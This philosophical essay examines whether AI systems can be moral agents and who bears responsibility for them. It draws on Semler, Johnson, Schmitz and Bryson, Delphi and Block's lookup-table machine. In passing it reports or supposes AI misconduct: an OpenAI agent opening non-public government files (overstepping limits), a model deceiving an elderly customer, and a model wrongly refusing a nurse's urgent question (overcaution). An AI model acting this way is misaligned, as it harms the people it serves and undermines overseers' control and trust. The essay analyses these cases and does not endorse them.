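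The robot must first be able to act. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler says that these states need not involve any feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich because of that belief, without the belief feeling like anything. A lecturer can want a whiteboard marker without any sensation of wanting it. Only theories that tie desire to pleasure imply otherwise, and Semler objects that if getting what one desires causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire.

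This shows that feeling is not part of every belief or desire, but Semler's examples are unfelt states in people who are otherwise conscious. John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it, and on his view the robot would have no beliefs. Semler's argument is therefore most persuasive to readers who already think that what a state does makes it a belief.

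Responding to moral reasons has three parts. In Semler's example, a man can take a quick path home, on which he will injure a bystander, or a slower one, on which nobody gets hurt. He has to notice that an injury is likely, treat it as a reason against the quick path, and take the slower one because of it. Feelings often help people do this, but she argues that there are other ways. A person can learn from a report that someone is in pain, or recognise a violation of rights from its definition.

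Véliz argues that an agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler replies that people sometimes do the right thing even when their feelings oppose it, and that fear and self-interest often mislead them. She cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that unmanned weapons might behave better than soldiers because they never get frightened or frustrated.

The toy refusal model has some of what Semler requires. It detects a harm cue, and its answer would probably have been different without one. But it does not treat the harm as a reason, because the cue only adds to a score and the model cannot weigh it against new kinds of consideration. If another system did all three things, as the man on the path does, it would be hard to deny, just because it felt nothing, that it responded to reasons. This is the strongest part of Semler's argument. Anyone who still denies it has to explain what feeling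 adds, and the most promising explanation concerns what the system understands about pain.

### The concept of pain

A moral agent needs moral concepts. Toddlers act, but Semler says they are not yet moral agents because they lack these concepts. She thinks having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, including in new combinations. Some morally important concepts, such as equality, have no obvious connection with feeling. Others do, but people can have them without having had the feeling, just as someone can know what sandpaper is, and that it is rough, without ever having touched any.

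Pain is a much harder case, because how it feels seems to be the most important thing about it. Semler distinguishes a first-personal concept of pain, which includes knowing what it feels like, from a third-personal one, which people use when they think about pain in others. A robot with only the third-personal concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this would be enough for the robot to know and fulfil its obligations.

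Semler considers an objection from Raffaele Rodogno, who compares moral wrongness with the colour red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she could not grasp why some colours calm people, because this depends on how the colours look. Similarly, he argues, an agent without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler answers that the woman obviously still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue is calming and even how it affects the brain.

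The comparison may help Rodogno more than Semler allows. The blind woman knows that blue is calming because sighted people have said so, or because scientists have relied on what sighted people said. An agent that had never felt anything would likewise have to learn from others that pain is bad. A patient who has taken morphine may say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers him. To judge whether it is still bad for him, most people can at least try to imagine what he means and compare it with some discomfort of their own. The unfeeling agent would have to ask him, or work from what similar patients had said. It might well reach the right answer, but it could not check any part of it against its own experience.

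It is unclear how much this matters for moral agency. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable for them to burn others. But they still have other unpleasant feelings, such as grief and nausea, so they are not examples of agents without unpleasant feelings. Much of morality also has little to do with pain. A student who cheats in an exam treats the others unfairly even if nobody finds out or suffers for it, and an agent could apparently understand that without having suffered itself.

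Semler therefore gives good reasons to think that an unfeeling agent could use moral concepts and have obligations. It is less clear that such an agent could see for itself why suffering is bad. Her appeal to philosophical zombies, which by definition use concepts just as people do, helps her case only if using a concept correctly is all there is to having it, and her opponents deny this about the concept of pain.

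### Moral understanding

Someone who looked up every verdict in a reliable rule book might do the right thing for the right listed reason without understanding it. Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding. Suppose it is wrong to help a stranger open a neighbour's lock because this would let a thief in. A person who understands this can follow an explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can work out the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, and can do the same in a similar case, such as when the stranger wants the neighbour's email password. Semler points out that these are abilities to reason, none of which requires a feeling.

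The usual objection is that this leaves out empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, while affective empathy is feeling some of it oneself. Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency needs affective empathy. In her account, psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, whereas for autistic people it is the other way round. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they are not moral agents, the reason may be poor self-control rather than a lack of affective empathy. The evidence does not settle this, because psychopaths differ from other people in several ways and no psychopath is entirely without feeling.

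Véliz requires only a basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain, from which an agent can work out the rest. Semler doubts that moral understanding comes from this acquaintance. Having been sad does not entitle someone to say that she understands depression, and a depressed person could reasonably resent the claim. A man can understand why a woman's treatment at work matters morally although he has never experienced it. People also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they have no idea what its suffering is like.

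These examples show that moral understanding can reach well beyond a person's own experience, but not that it can begin without any experience. Semler acknowledges this, since every known being with moral understanding is conscious. The octopus example may even support Véliz, because people who think it wrong to hurt an octopus usually assume that its suffering hurts as theirs does. Semler challenges her opponents to explain how an agent could learn from a little felt pain about harms quite unlike it. Possibly, an agent can learn from a single pain what it is for something to be bad for the one who undergoes it, and then learn about other harms by comparison. If so, an unfeeling agent would lack an important route to moral understanding, though it might still find another.

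### Motivation

An agent could know what is right and have no inclination to do it. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that belief never moves anyone to act morally without some passion. In her view, an algorithm that feels nothing would have no such passion and so no moral motivation.

Semler answers that a desire can move an agent without being felt. The robot could want other people to be well off and help them for that reason. She adds that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If people sometimes help others because it is right, however they will feel afterwards, then a feeling is not always the motive. Kant went further, holding that moral action should not depend on desire at all. An unfeeling agent might even have fewer selfish desires than a person, since getting what it wanted would bring it no enjoyment.

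The point about pleasure does not fully answer Véliz's objection. She need not claim that people help others in order to feel good. A mother who runs to a crying child is not seeking pleasure, but her distress at the crying may be part of caring about the child. Semler's better answer is that the role of desires is to direct action, and Hume's theory requires only that something besides belief does this. This leaves open whether an unfelt desire for someone's welfare counts as caring. Some theories of responsibility treat felt emotions as central, and Semler accepts that people who hold them will not be convinced.

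She thinks she has shifted the burden of proof onto those who require consciousness for moral agency, but she admits that her argument about understanding is not definitive. She does not claim that existing systems are moral agents. In her view, cash machines and simple chatbots still do not qualify, and although some AI systems already use moral concepts accurately, accurate use may not be enough to have those concepts. She expects the necessary capacities to be difficult to build, especially without the help that consciousness gives people.

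### Corporations

People often hold companies morally responsible without supposing that a company has feelings of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this practice in their work on group agency. Migle Laukyte (2017) explains in *Artificial agents among us* that they count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, has states that set how things should be, and can act to bring the two into line. To be responsible, it must also face a morally significant choice and be able to judge the options.

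A company's judgement can differ from the judgements of the people in it. Suppose three directors of a chemical firm have agreed to close a plant if a leak is dangerous and nobody can repair it.

| | Is the leak dangerous? | Is it beyond repair? | Should the plant close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

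If the directors vote on each of the two questions about the leak and act on the results, the firm closes the plant, although two of the three directors think it should stay open. The firm acts on two reasons, and only one director accepts both. This makes it plausible that the firm is an agent in its own right. If it is, an agent can apparently act for reasons without feeling anything itself.

Defenders of the consciousness requirement reply that a corporation's directors are conscious. A firm notices that a leak is hurting people because somebody in it notices, and it can be ashamed only in the sense that its staff are. Semler takes this reply seriously enough not to rest her own argument on corporations. The comparison with corporations shows that the feelings need not belong to the agent that acts, but it leaves open whether there could be moral agency if nobody involved felt anything.

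A language model falls between a firm and Semler's robot. People with feelings wrote the texts it learned from and chose which of its replies training should reward. But a firm's directors can react to a leak that nobody foresaw, whereas the reactions of the people who chose the replies affect a frozen model only through weights that training has already set. Laukyte says that List and Pettit seem to reject the parallel between group agents and artificial ones, though the artificial agent they had in mind was a very simple robot. Laukyte thinks that artificial agents that meet the same conditions as groups should have similar rights.

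### Gudmunsen's argument from ignorance of other minds

If moral agency requires felt experience, people need some way of finding out who has such experience. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Zacharus Gudmunsen (2023) uses this difficulty to argue against the requirement. In the usual version of the argument, nobody knows whether anyone else is conscious, yet people competently judge who is a moral agent, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. Gudmunsen thinks this version fails because people have ample evidence that other humans are conscious. Other humans resemble them in body, behaviour and evolutionary history, and the idea that only one human has feelings explains nothing.

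He therefore restricts the argument to non-humans. Experts disagree about whether fish can feel pain, and they have even less evidence about machines. A defender of the requirement might point out that viewers of *Star Trek* readily accept the alien Worf as a responsible being, while the android Data needed a whole episode to establish his standing. Gudmunsen replies that Worf is played by a human in facial prosthetics, so viewers are judging a human face, and that they would be much less sure about an intelligent gas. If people cannot tell which non-humans are conscious, he argues, their judgements about non-human moral agents cannot depend on consciousness, so moral agency cannot require it in non-humans.

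Himma had already answered an argument of this kind. He argued that if moral agency requires consciousness and people cannot tell which beings are conscious, it follows only that they cannot tell which beings are moral agents. Gudmunsen responds by imagining a planet where half of the watery liquid is H2O, half is a different compound, and nobody can ever tell them apart. He thinks the inhabitants' word "water" would cover both. In the same way, he says, the meaning of "moral agent" cannot depend on something the term's users cannot detect.

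But on Gudmunsen's planet the two liquids are equally common, and the inhabitants learned the word from both, whereas people learned to apply "moral agent" to humans, who by his own account are known to be conscious. A better comparison is an ordinary planet where every familiar sample is H2O and a traveller brings home a bottle of something that looks the same. Even if the inhabitants can't tell whether it is water, it may not be. Similarly, bacterial and viral infections were different diseases even when physicians could not tell them apart.

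Gudmunsen also argues that a theory of moral agency should not favour humans by setting a condition that people can check only in humans. This argument is stronger when the question is how to act. Nick Barrow (2022), in *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's article, likewise worries that sentience is private while a great deal depends on who counts as a moral agent. Véliz says that those who think algorithms are sentient must prove it, as they would for rocks. Barrow answers that rocks do not affect people's lives as algorithms do, so a mistake about algorithms would matter more. A court or regulator would certainly find a test of behaviour and reasoning easier to apply, which is a reason to use one even if consciousness is what makes something a moral agent.

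Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about whether something is conscious. Gudmunsen reports an argument by Peter Carruthers and David Papineau that "conscious" might refer equally well to a pattern of processing or to the particular brain activity that carries it out in humans. Humans have both. An animal or machine with the processing but not that brain activity would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. The argument assumes a disputed form of materialism, but if it is correct, a strict consciousness requirement would not settle whether some machines are moral agents, even if scientists knew everything about how they work.

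Gudmunsen rejects the requirement but does not consider existing machines moral agents. He thinks a moral agent must be both autonomous and adequately responsive to moral reasons, and that no artificial system yet meets both conditions.

### Access consciousness in a language model

Semler does require access consciousness, which she considers straightforwardly necessary for moral agency. An agent could hardly act because of a likely injury if information about it could not reach the agent's reasoning or memory. The toy refusal model fails this requirement because the harm cue affects only one score. A full-sized language model, by contrast, can refuse a request because it mentions a neighbour's lock, cite the lock when the user asks why, and bring it up again ten messages later.

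These outward signs suggest access, but they can mislead, as they did with the bus that braked for a yellow coat. The model might refuse because of one feature of the request and base its explanation on another. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the model for a single representation of the harm that contributes to the refusal, the explanation and the later remark.

Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, describes an arrangement of this kind in people. Many specialised processes run side by side, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Researchers could test for something similar in a language model by altering one internal pattern and checking whether its answers, explanations and plans all changed to match. A positive result would be good evidence that the model had the access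 Semler requires. It would be evidence of felt experience only to someone who also believed that feeling consists in making information widely available, as some supporters of the theory do. Véliz would not have to accept that belief, because a zombie would pass the same test.

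## The view that ethics applies only to the people who build and use the system

Nobody has established whether a language model has the access consciousness that Semler requires, let alone whether it feels anything. Meanwhile, someone still has to be responsible for what these systems do. A widely held view is that ethics applies to the company that trains a model, the business that deploys it and the person who types the request, and that the model is only a tool they use. On this view, a chatbot that tells a burglar how to open a lock has done nothing wrong, though its makers may have.

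### Johnson's moral entities

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that such systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from the standard theory of action that Semler also uses, in which mental states, including an intention, cause what an agent does. Her version also requires that the action affect someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers easily meet every condition except the one about mental states. For example, when a program switches off a life-support machine, a change inside the computer causes a signal that leaves a patient worse off.

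Johnson denies that computers have mental states, and says that even if people stretched the term to cover them, computers would still lack an "intending to act". She imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something reprehensible. Both see a gun within reach, but only John picks it up and shoots. On her account, the difference is that John freely formed an intention. Some programs also behave unpredictably, but she says nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, so this part of her case will persuade few people who do not already share her view of it.

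Johnson also distinguishes computer systems from natural objects such as stones, which have no purpose. Designers arrange a computer system to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. She calls this the system's intentionality, and says that it combines with the designer's and the user's when someone uses the system to act. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded. Johnson therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat the explosion as the mine's independent act.

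Johnson extends this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. Johnson replies that it still learns in the way its designer programmed it to, and that people who launch something they do not fully understand are risking other people's safety. The same holds for a language model, since a developer who cannot predict each response still chose to train and release it.

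Johnson calls it a mistake to suppose that morality applies only to the humans who use computers, and wants people to evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a search engine, where the order of the results influences what people see, whatever each user intends. Brey (2014) proposes calling things that make a moral difference in this way "moral factors" rather than moral agents. The most defensible version of the view is therefore that only people can act morally and bear responsibility, although the systems they build can be morally well or badly designed.

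Johnson's argument rests partly on the claim that computers, however independently they behave, will be products of human decisions. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, doubt that this can exclude machines from moral agency. Humans did not create themselves either, and a standard of independence loose enough to include humans will probably include some machines too. Johnson could answer that parents have far less control over a child than a developer has over a model. A developer can inspect thousands of a model's possible answers, keep the ones they like and restore an earlier version if the results disappoint. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it matters more to how much responsibility the developer bears than to whether the model could ever be an agent.

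### Accountability as a way of maintaining a society

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on freedom. They argue that if the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve a society, as they think most functionalist moral philosophers assume, then it makes sense to hold something accountable only if doing so can reliably influence it. People dislike losing their liberty, status and jobs, and they cannot simply turn these aversions off. They can also understand and negotiate rules. Schmitz and Bryson find this combination only in adult humans who share enough culture to communicate.

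A developer can build a system that responds to rewards and penalties, but the developer, an operator or a hacker can also remove that response or delete every record of the penalty. If a court fined the toy refusal model, its three numbers would not change. An engineer could improve its conduct by changing them, but this would be a repair, like the remedies Floridi and Sanders proposed for misbehaving programs. Schmitz and Bryson comment that nobody would say that swatting a fly holds it responsible.

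This argument does not depend on consciousness, so it would still stand if Semler is right that an unfeeling robot could respond to moral reasons. A different objection is that, if the aim is better behaviour, retraining may improve a model more dependably than prison improves people, so the purpose of accountability does not obviously exclude machines. The best reply is that a model does not retrain itself. Somebody has to decide to pay for the retraining, and a penalty can affect that decision only if it falls on whoever controls the weights.

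Schmitz and Bryson are mainly concerned with government offices. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility drains away because people have wrongly treated something as a moral agent. Imagine that a benefits office refuses a disabled man's claim. The clerk tells him that the system decided, the manager says that the supplier built the system, and the supplier says that the office chose the settings. Schmitz and Bryson argue that such muddles come from how people design the technology and the institution, and that three rules would prevent them:

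1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI.
2. Make sure that people can verify whether the system's output is correct and appropriate.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not weaken the office's ability to carry out the law faithfully and to provide long-term stability.

People can verify a model's output without understanding its weights. If a model highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and see whether it found the right ones. Without such a check, the rule that humans are accountable can itself cause injustice. Schmitz and Bryson cite Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a machine they were supposedly overseeing but could not control. If the benefits clerk has forty seconds per claim and no power to overrule the system, punishing her protects the people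 who designed her job.

They also reject the description of AI as a mere tool, because current systems are too general and independent to be one. They compare AI to an organisation's muscles and ligaments, which increase what it can do but should not set its direction. One of their reasons for caution would apply even to a machine with excellent morals. Officials differ in outlook, and some question instructions or report abuses that others would let pass. Replacing them all with one model would remove that variety, and with it some of the office's ability to resist a bad government.

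### How blame might move

Chiang and Véliz both fear that talk of moral machines will help the people behind them escape blame. In 2006, Johnson likewise feared that crediting computers with independent agency would separate their behaviour from the people who create and deploy them, and encourage the belief that technology follows its own course and nobody can change it. She seems to have had some reason to worry. Floridi and Sanders, in a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, write that once people accept that the source of an evil may not be human, they can "stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual".

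Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 and still pending in 2026, would declare AI systems non-sentient and make only the people who build or use them liable for the harm they cause. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, said he mainly wanted to prevent people from defending themselves by blaming the AI. The liability rule could do this without the declaration about sentience. In many places, dog owners are liable for their dogs' bites even though no law declares that dogs feel nothing.

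A harder problem is that there may be nobody to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap": the maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it, but neither can the machine. Johnson's point about risk closes much of this gap. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation in a million, and the company serves ten million conversations a day. The company should expect about ten such cases daily, so it is answerable for accepting that rate, even though it cannot predict which users will be affected.

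The gap is wider when a model fails in a way that no test has revealed. It is then fair to judge the company by whether it looked hard enough for such failures, and sometimes it will have. People already accept this in medicine, where a properly tested drug occasionally injures someone and a compensation fund pays without finding anyone at fault.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) thinks that evaluating a model's ethics as though it were a person is too narrow. She uses List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility, which include having the control needed to choose between the options. A model might correctly represent one action as better than another and still be unable to bring it about. Dai recommends treating an AI system as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims contest what it should do. If a model refuses to discuss abortion, for example, one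 should ask who decided this, whom they consulted and how anyone can challenge the decision. These are good questions, and judging the model's character would not answer them.

### Delphi

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that produced moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. Users could question it on a public website. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to please your child as bad, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. It could also output agreement or disagreement with a statement, and its output for the claim that women and men should not receive equal pay was disagreement. In a third task it compared two actions, and rated stabbing someone *with* a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing someone *over* a cheeseburger.

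Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, and widened their criticism to all such systems in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They describe Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as a combination of five existing collections of text with human judgements attached. Three drew largely or entirely on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Paid online workers supplied the judgements, and where the collections recorded their demographics, most were white and American. The Delphi team also had workers assess whether a model's moral judgements were plausible. Three workers assessed each example, and a simple majority decided.

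Some of the material was not about morality. Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is unwise but wrongs nobody, yet Delphi answered "it's bad". It answered "you shouldn't" for both Mormons and pregnant women drinking coffee, although the first case concerns a religious rule and the second concerns health.

The more basic criticism is about averaging. Training of this kind rewards the model for giving a high probability to whatever the workers said. Suppose that 100 workers judge the same situation, and that 70 call it wrong and 30 call it okay. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of *p*, its total error is

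−70 ln *p* − 30 ln(1 − *p*).

The error is about 69 when *p* is 0.5, 61 when it is 0.7 and 76 when it is 0.9, and the minimum is at 0.7. A perfectly trained model would therefore learn exactly how these workers are divided. But if the website displays only the more likely answer, every visitor reads "It's wrong" and never sees the opinion of the other 30 workers.

Talat and colleagues argue that averaging people's judgements works for questions with a checkable answer. In one contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses came very close to the true figure. Moral answers can't be checked by measurement in this way, and majorities have been badly wrong. Most people in some parts of Europe today hold prejudices against Roma, and a model that learned from them could repeat these as moral common sense. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because dissenters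 argued with the majority. Talat and colleagues conclude that ethics is a continuing debate, which a summary of existing opinions cannot replace.

Talat and colleagues also argue that a system which cannot be held accountable should not make moral judgements. The workers who supplied the judgements could in principle answer for them, but they did not control how Delphi recombined them or know what it would output. Delphi's verdicts therefore appeared to come from people in general, although no person or company took responsibility for them. Talat and colleagues consider such judgements dangerous because nobody can contest them.

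The Delphi team had described their system as a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right without prescribing what they should do. They acknowledged that its judgements mainly reflected English-speaking culture in the United States, and the website later carried a warning against using its output as advice. In a revised version of their paper, they answered that AI systems with millions of users were already making decisions with moral implications, so researchers could not avoid the problem by leaving morality out. They also reported that Delphi was biased and inconsistent. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the work in 2025.

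The critics are right that "descriptive" does not fit what Delphi displayed. "It's wrong" expresses an opinion, whereas a description would be "Seventy per cent of the people we asked think this is wrong". The team could have avoided this objection by showing how opinion was divided, which is what the model learned in training.

The claim about accountability is too strong. An anonymous pamphlet can contain a sound moral argument, and readers can test it without knowing whom to hold responsible. Delphi, by contrast, gave verdicts without arguments, so visitors could only trust it or ignore it. Current language models do give reasons, and a user can dispute them. But a user who persuades a frozen model changes only that conversation, whereas the debates that Talat and colleagues have in mind make progress because people change one another's minds lastingly.

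Some proponents of this view suggest that engineers should treat safety like seat belts, which protect passengers without understanding ethics. This works well when designers know the danger in advance. A chatbot, however, receives requests that nobody anticipated, and a fixed rule against discussing locks would block locksmiths as well as burglars. The Delphi team therefore had a point, because even someone who assigns all responsibility to people may want a system that can detect which details matter morally.

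### Judging the system as well as its makers

Blaming a machine need not reduce its maker's blame, though defenders of this view often write as if it must. If a nightclub owner tells a bouncer to rough up a customer, the owner is no less guilty because the bouncer is guilty too. Likewise, even if a language model were a full moral agent, the company that trained it badly would be just as much at fault.

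People can also judge a system's conduct without thinking that it deserves blame. Saying that a model deceived an elderly customer about a pension describes what happened and helps establish what the developer should have prevented. Someone who insisted that only people can behave well or badly would find it harder to state the complaint against the company.

This answers the argument that blaming a machine must excuse its maker, but Chiang and Johnson are predicting what people will do. A tired official may well stop investigating once she has a culprit, even if blaming the machine doesn't logically clear its maker. If experiments showed that people blamed companies less after hearing a model described as a moral agent, that would be a good reason to describe models differently in courts and newspapers, but it would not be evidence about whether models are moral agents.

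### Behdadi and Munthe's question about practices

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about artificial moral agents has become unproductive. One side holds that moral agency requires rationality, free will and consciousness, while the other holds that it requires only certain kinds of behaviour, and the two often mean different things by "moral agent". A hospital or a ministry cannot work out what to do from either definition. Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far artificial systems should take part in the practices that normally presuppose moral agency, and they think people can discuss this without using the term.

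Their proposal lets us consider each practice separately. Suppose the hospital's language model for screening drug requests wrongly rejects one, and a patient suffers as a result.

| Practice | What the model can contribute | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | Reasons, which may not describe the actual cause | Check the reasons against records and tests |
| Accepting correction | A different answer for the rest of the conversation | Retrain the model or change its instructions |
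| Promising to do better | The words, which do not affect later conversations unless the service stores them | Make the promise and keep it |
| Compensating the patient | Nothing, since it has no property | Pay |
| Undergoing a penalty | Nothing that lasts, since its owners can undo any effect | Bear the penalty if they were at fault |

On this evidence, a model can take part to some extent in explanation and correction, and hardly at all in the rest, though this could change. Behdadi and Munthe mention John Sullins's suggestion that people might treat machines like dogs trained for particular tasks. For very advanced machines, they think a better comparison is children, whose responsibility grows as they develop. They also mention Sven Nyholm's idea that machines and people might share agency when they work together.

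They identify a difficulty with their own view, which they call the demarcation problem. Any standard that keeps machines out of these practices may also exclude some people who belong in them, while any standard that includes all those people may let in machines that don't belong. For instance, requiring a good memory of past promises would exclude some people with dementia as well as a frozen model.

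The proposal still raises some of the older questions. Whether a practice should include machines depends partly on its purpose, and many philosophers think punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve. On their view, we must decide whether a machine could deserve punishment before we can decide whether to punish it. Behdadi and Munthe accept that anyone who wants to assign responsibility by its social benefits has to argue against such theories. Their approach is most useful for practices like explanation and correction, where an institution can see whether including a machine makes things better.

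### Two cases from practice in 2026

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Chiang compared to a character sheet, addresses the model as a reader with values. It encourages Claude to regard those values as its own and allows it to refuse instructions, even Anthropic's, as a conscientious objector. It likens Anthropic in some respects to a parent raising a child. The document also treats Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Anthropic apologises in it for any costs the company may be needlessly imposing if Claude is a moral patient.

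The constitution is good evidence that Anthropic, a leading developer, does not regard ethics as a matter for people alone, but it is poor evidence that Claude has values. Anthropic uses the document in training and would have a reason to write it this way even if doing so merely improved Claude's behaviour. A teacher may similarly tell five-year-olds that they are kind and share their toys, partly in the hope of making it true.

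Addressing the model this way does not relieve Anthropic of responsibility, since the company chose the model's values and gave it permission to refuse. If Claude wrongly refused to answer a nurse's urgent question, the hospital would complain to Anthropic. Chiang's worry still has some force, because a company that has told its product to regard the values it was given as its own might be tempted to blame the product's choices after an accident.

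The other case concerns an OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI answered for this at a parliamentary hearing. Schmitz and Bryson's account explains why this is sensible. Executives can produce records, change procedures and suffer consequences if they mislead the members, and the agent can do none of these things in any lasting way. But employers also have to answer for what their employees do at work, and employees are moral agents. The hearing is therefore compatible with every view of what the agent was. A member of parliament who agreed with Floridi and Sanders could call the agent the source of the intrusion and still put the same questions to OpenAI.

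## Whether the same behaviour from different inner workings counts the same

A parliamentary committee can question OpenAI without knowing how its agent works, because the company has to answer for the agent regardless. But whether the agent itself could act for moral reasons may depend on how it works. Danaher thinks no other evidence overrides behaviour, while Smids looks for the best explanation of the behaviour, and so also considers the design. The clearest way to test their disagreement is to compare two systems that behave identically but work differently inside.

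### The toy model as a table

The toy refusal model's two cues, h for harm and c for reassurance, have only four combinations, so a programmer could calculate the four refusal probabilities once, store them and delete the formula.

| h | c | Stored probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The new program finds the row that matches the request and draws a random number as before. If the table stores enough decimal places, no user could tell the two programs apart. They behave differently only after someone changes them. When the trainer corrected the untrained model on a single harmful request, the model also became more likely to refuse harmless ones, because the constant in the formula affects every case. Correcting one row of the table leaves the other three unchanged.

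Few people would call the formula a moral agent but the table just a list, since neither does anything that looks like thinking. The comparison is more interesting when the behaviour is as rich as a person's.

### Block's machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence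 of a toaster", even though it would pass any hour-long Turing test and, with a longer list, could pass a longer one.

Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The usual objections to behaviourism had not refuted this view. An actor can show pain without feeling it, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to require intelligence. Block's machine does this without intelligence, by repeating what others have written.

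Block denies that every program merely displays its programmers' intelligence. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas if the table machine makes a pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. He compares the table machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, because its processing would be just as elementary.

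His argument rules out only one kind of processing, and he does not conclude that a mind has to work like a human one. If Martians behaved as people do but reasoned by different methods, he would still call them intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's lookup-table machine, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. The table does behave oddly in some ways. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) points out that the judges must not compare their conversations, because a table with one reply per input would give the same answers to any two judges who typed the same things. But he adds that any program would repeat itself if someone reset it after each hour. A language model at temperature zero comes close to repeating itself in this way, so repetition is weak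 evidence that a system isn't thinking.

### The size of the table

Suppose that a message has 20 positions and that any of 50,000 words can fill each one. The number of possible messages is

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93,

or about 10^94. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store some hundred trillion rows. This covers only one message. For an hour's conversation, Block assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in a row, which gives 10^1500 conversations. McDermott, who lets the judge type longer messages, arrives at a table with about 10^17,500 entries.

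Block doesn't think this rescues the behaviourist, because a definition has to fit imaginary cases as well as real ones. A single conceivable machine that replies sensibly without intelligence is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as sensible replying. The same reasoning applies to moral agency. The table could contain refusals, apologies and well-argued objections to burglary. If the machine that prints them is not a moral agent, then moral agency cannot consist in behaving like a moral agent. Véliz's moral zombies support a similar conclusion, but they lack only feeling, whereas the table seems to lack reasoning too.

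Behaviour can be good evidence of thinking without defining it, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though a theatre can produce smoke without fire. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. They read him as claiming only that in the actual world, where nobody can build the lookup table, machines that do well in his test think.

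A real language model such as Llama 3.1 405B cannot hold a separate reply for each possible message. It has about 4 × 10^11 weights, and even Block's figure of 10^15 meaningful sentences, which counts only single sentences, is about 2,500 times larger. The model therefore has to use the same weights for enormous numbers of messages, and if it answers unfamiliar ones sensibly, the weights must capture something those messages have in common.

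This still leaves room for a program that combines a smaller table with tricks. Block himself suggests those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting key words. If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. McDermott replies that no short list of tricks makes the table small enough. Suppose a judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the program what his name is. A program that stores the name can merge vast numbers of branches that differ only in the name, but it still has to follow the topic, the grammar and the meaning. Solving those problems would take serious research in artificial intelligence, and it would no longer be obvious that the resulting program was mindless.

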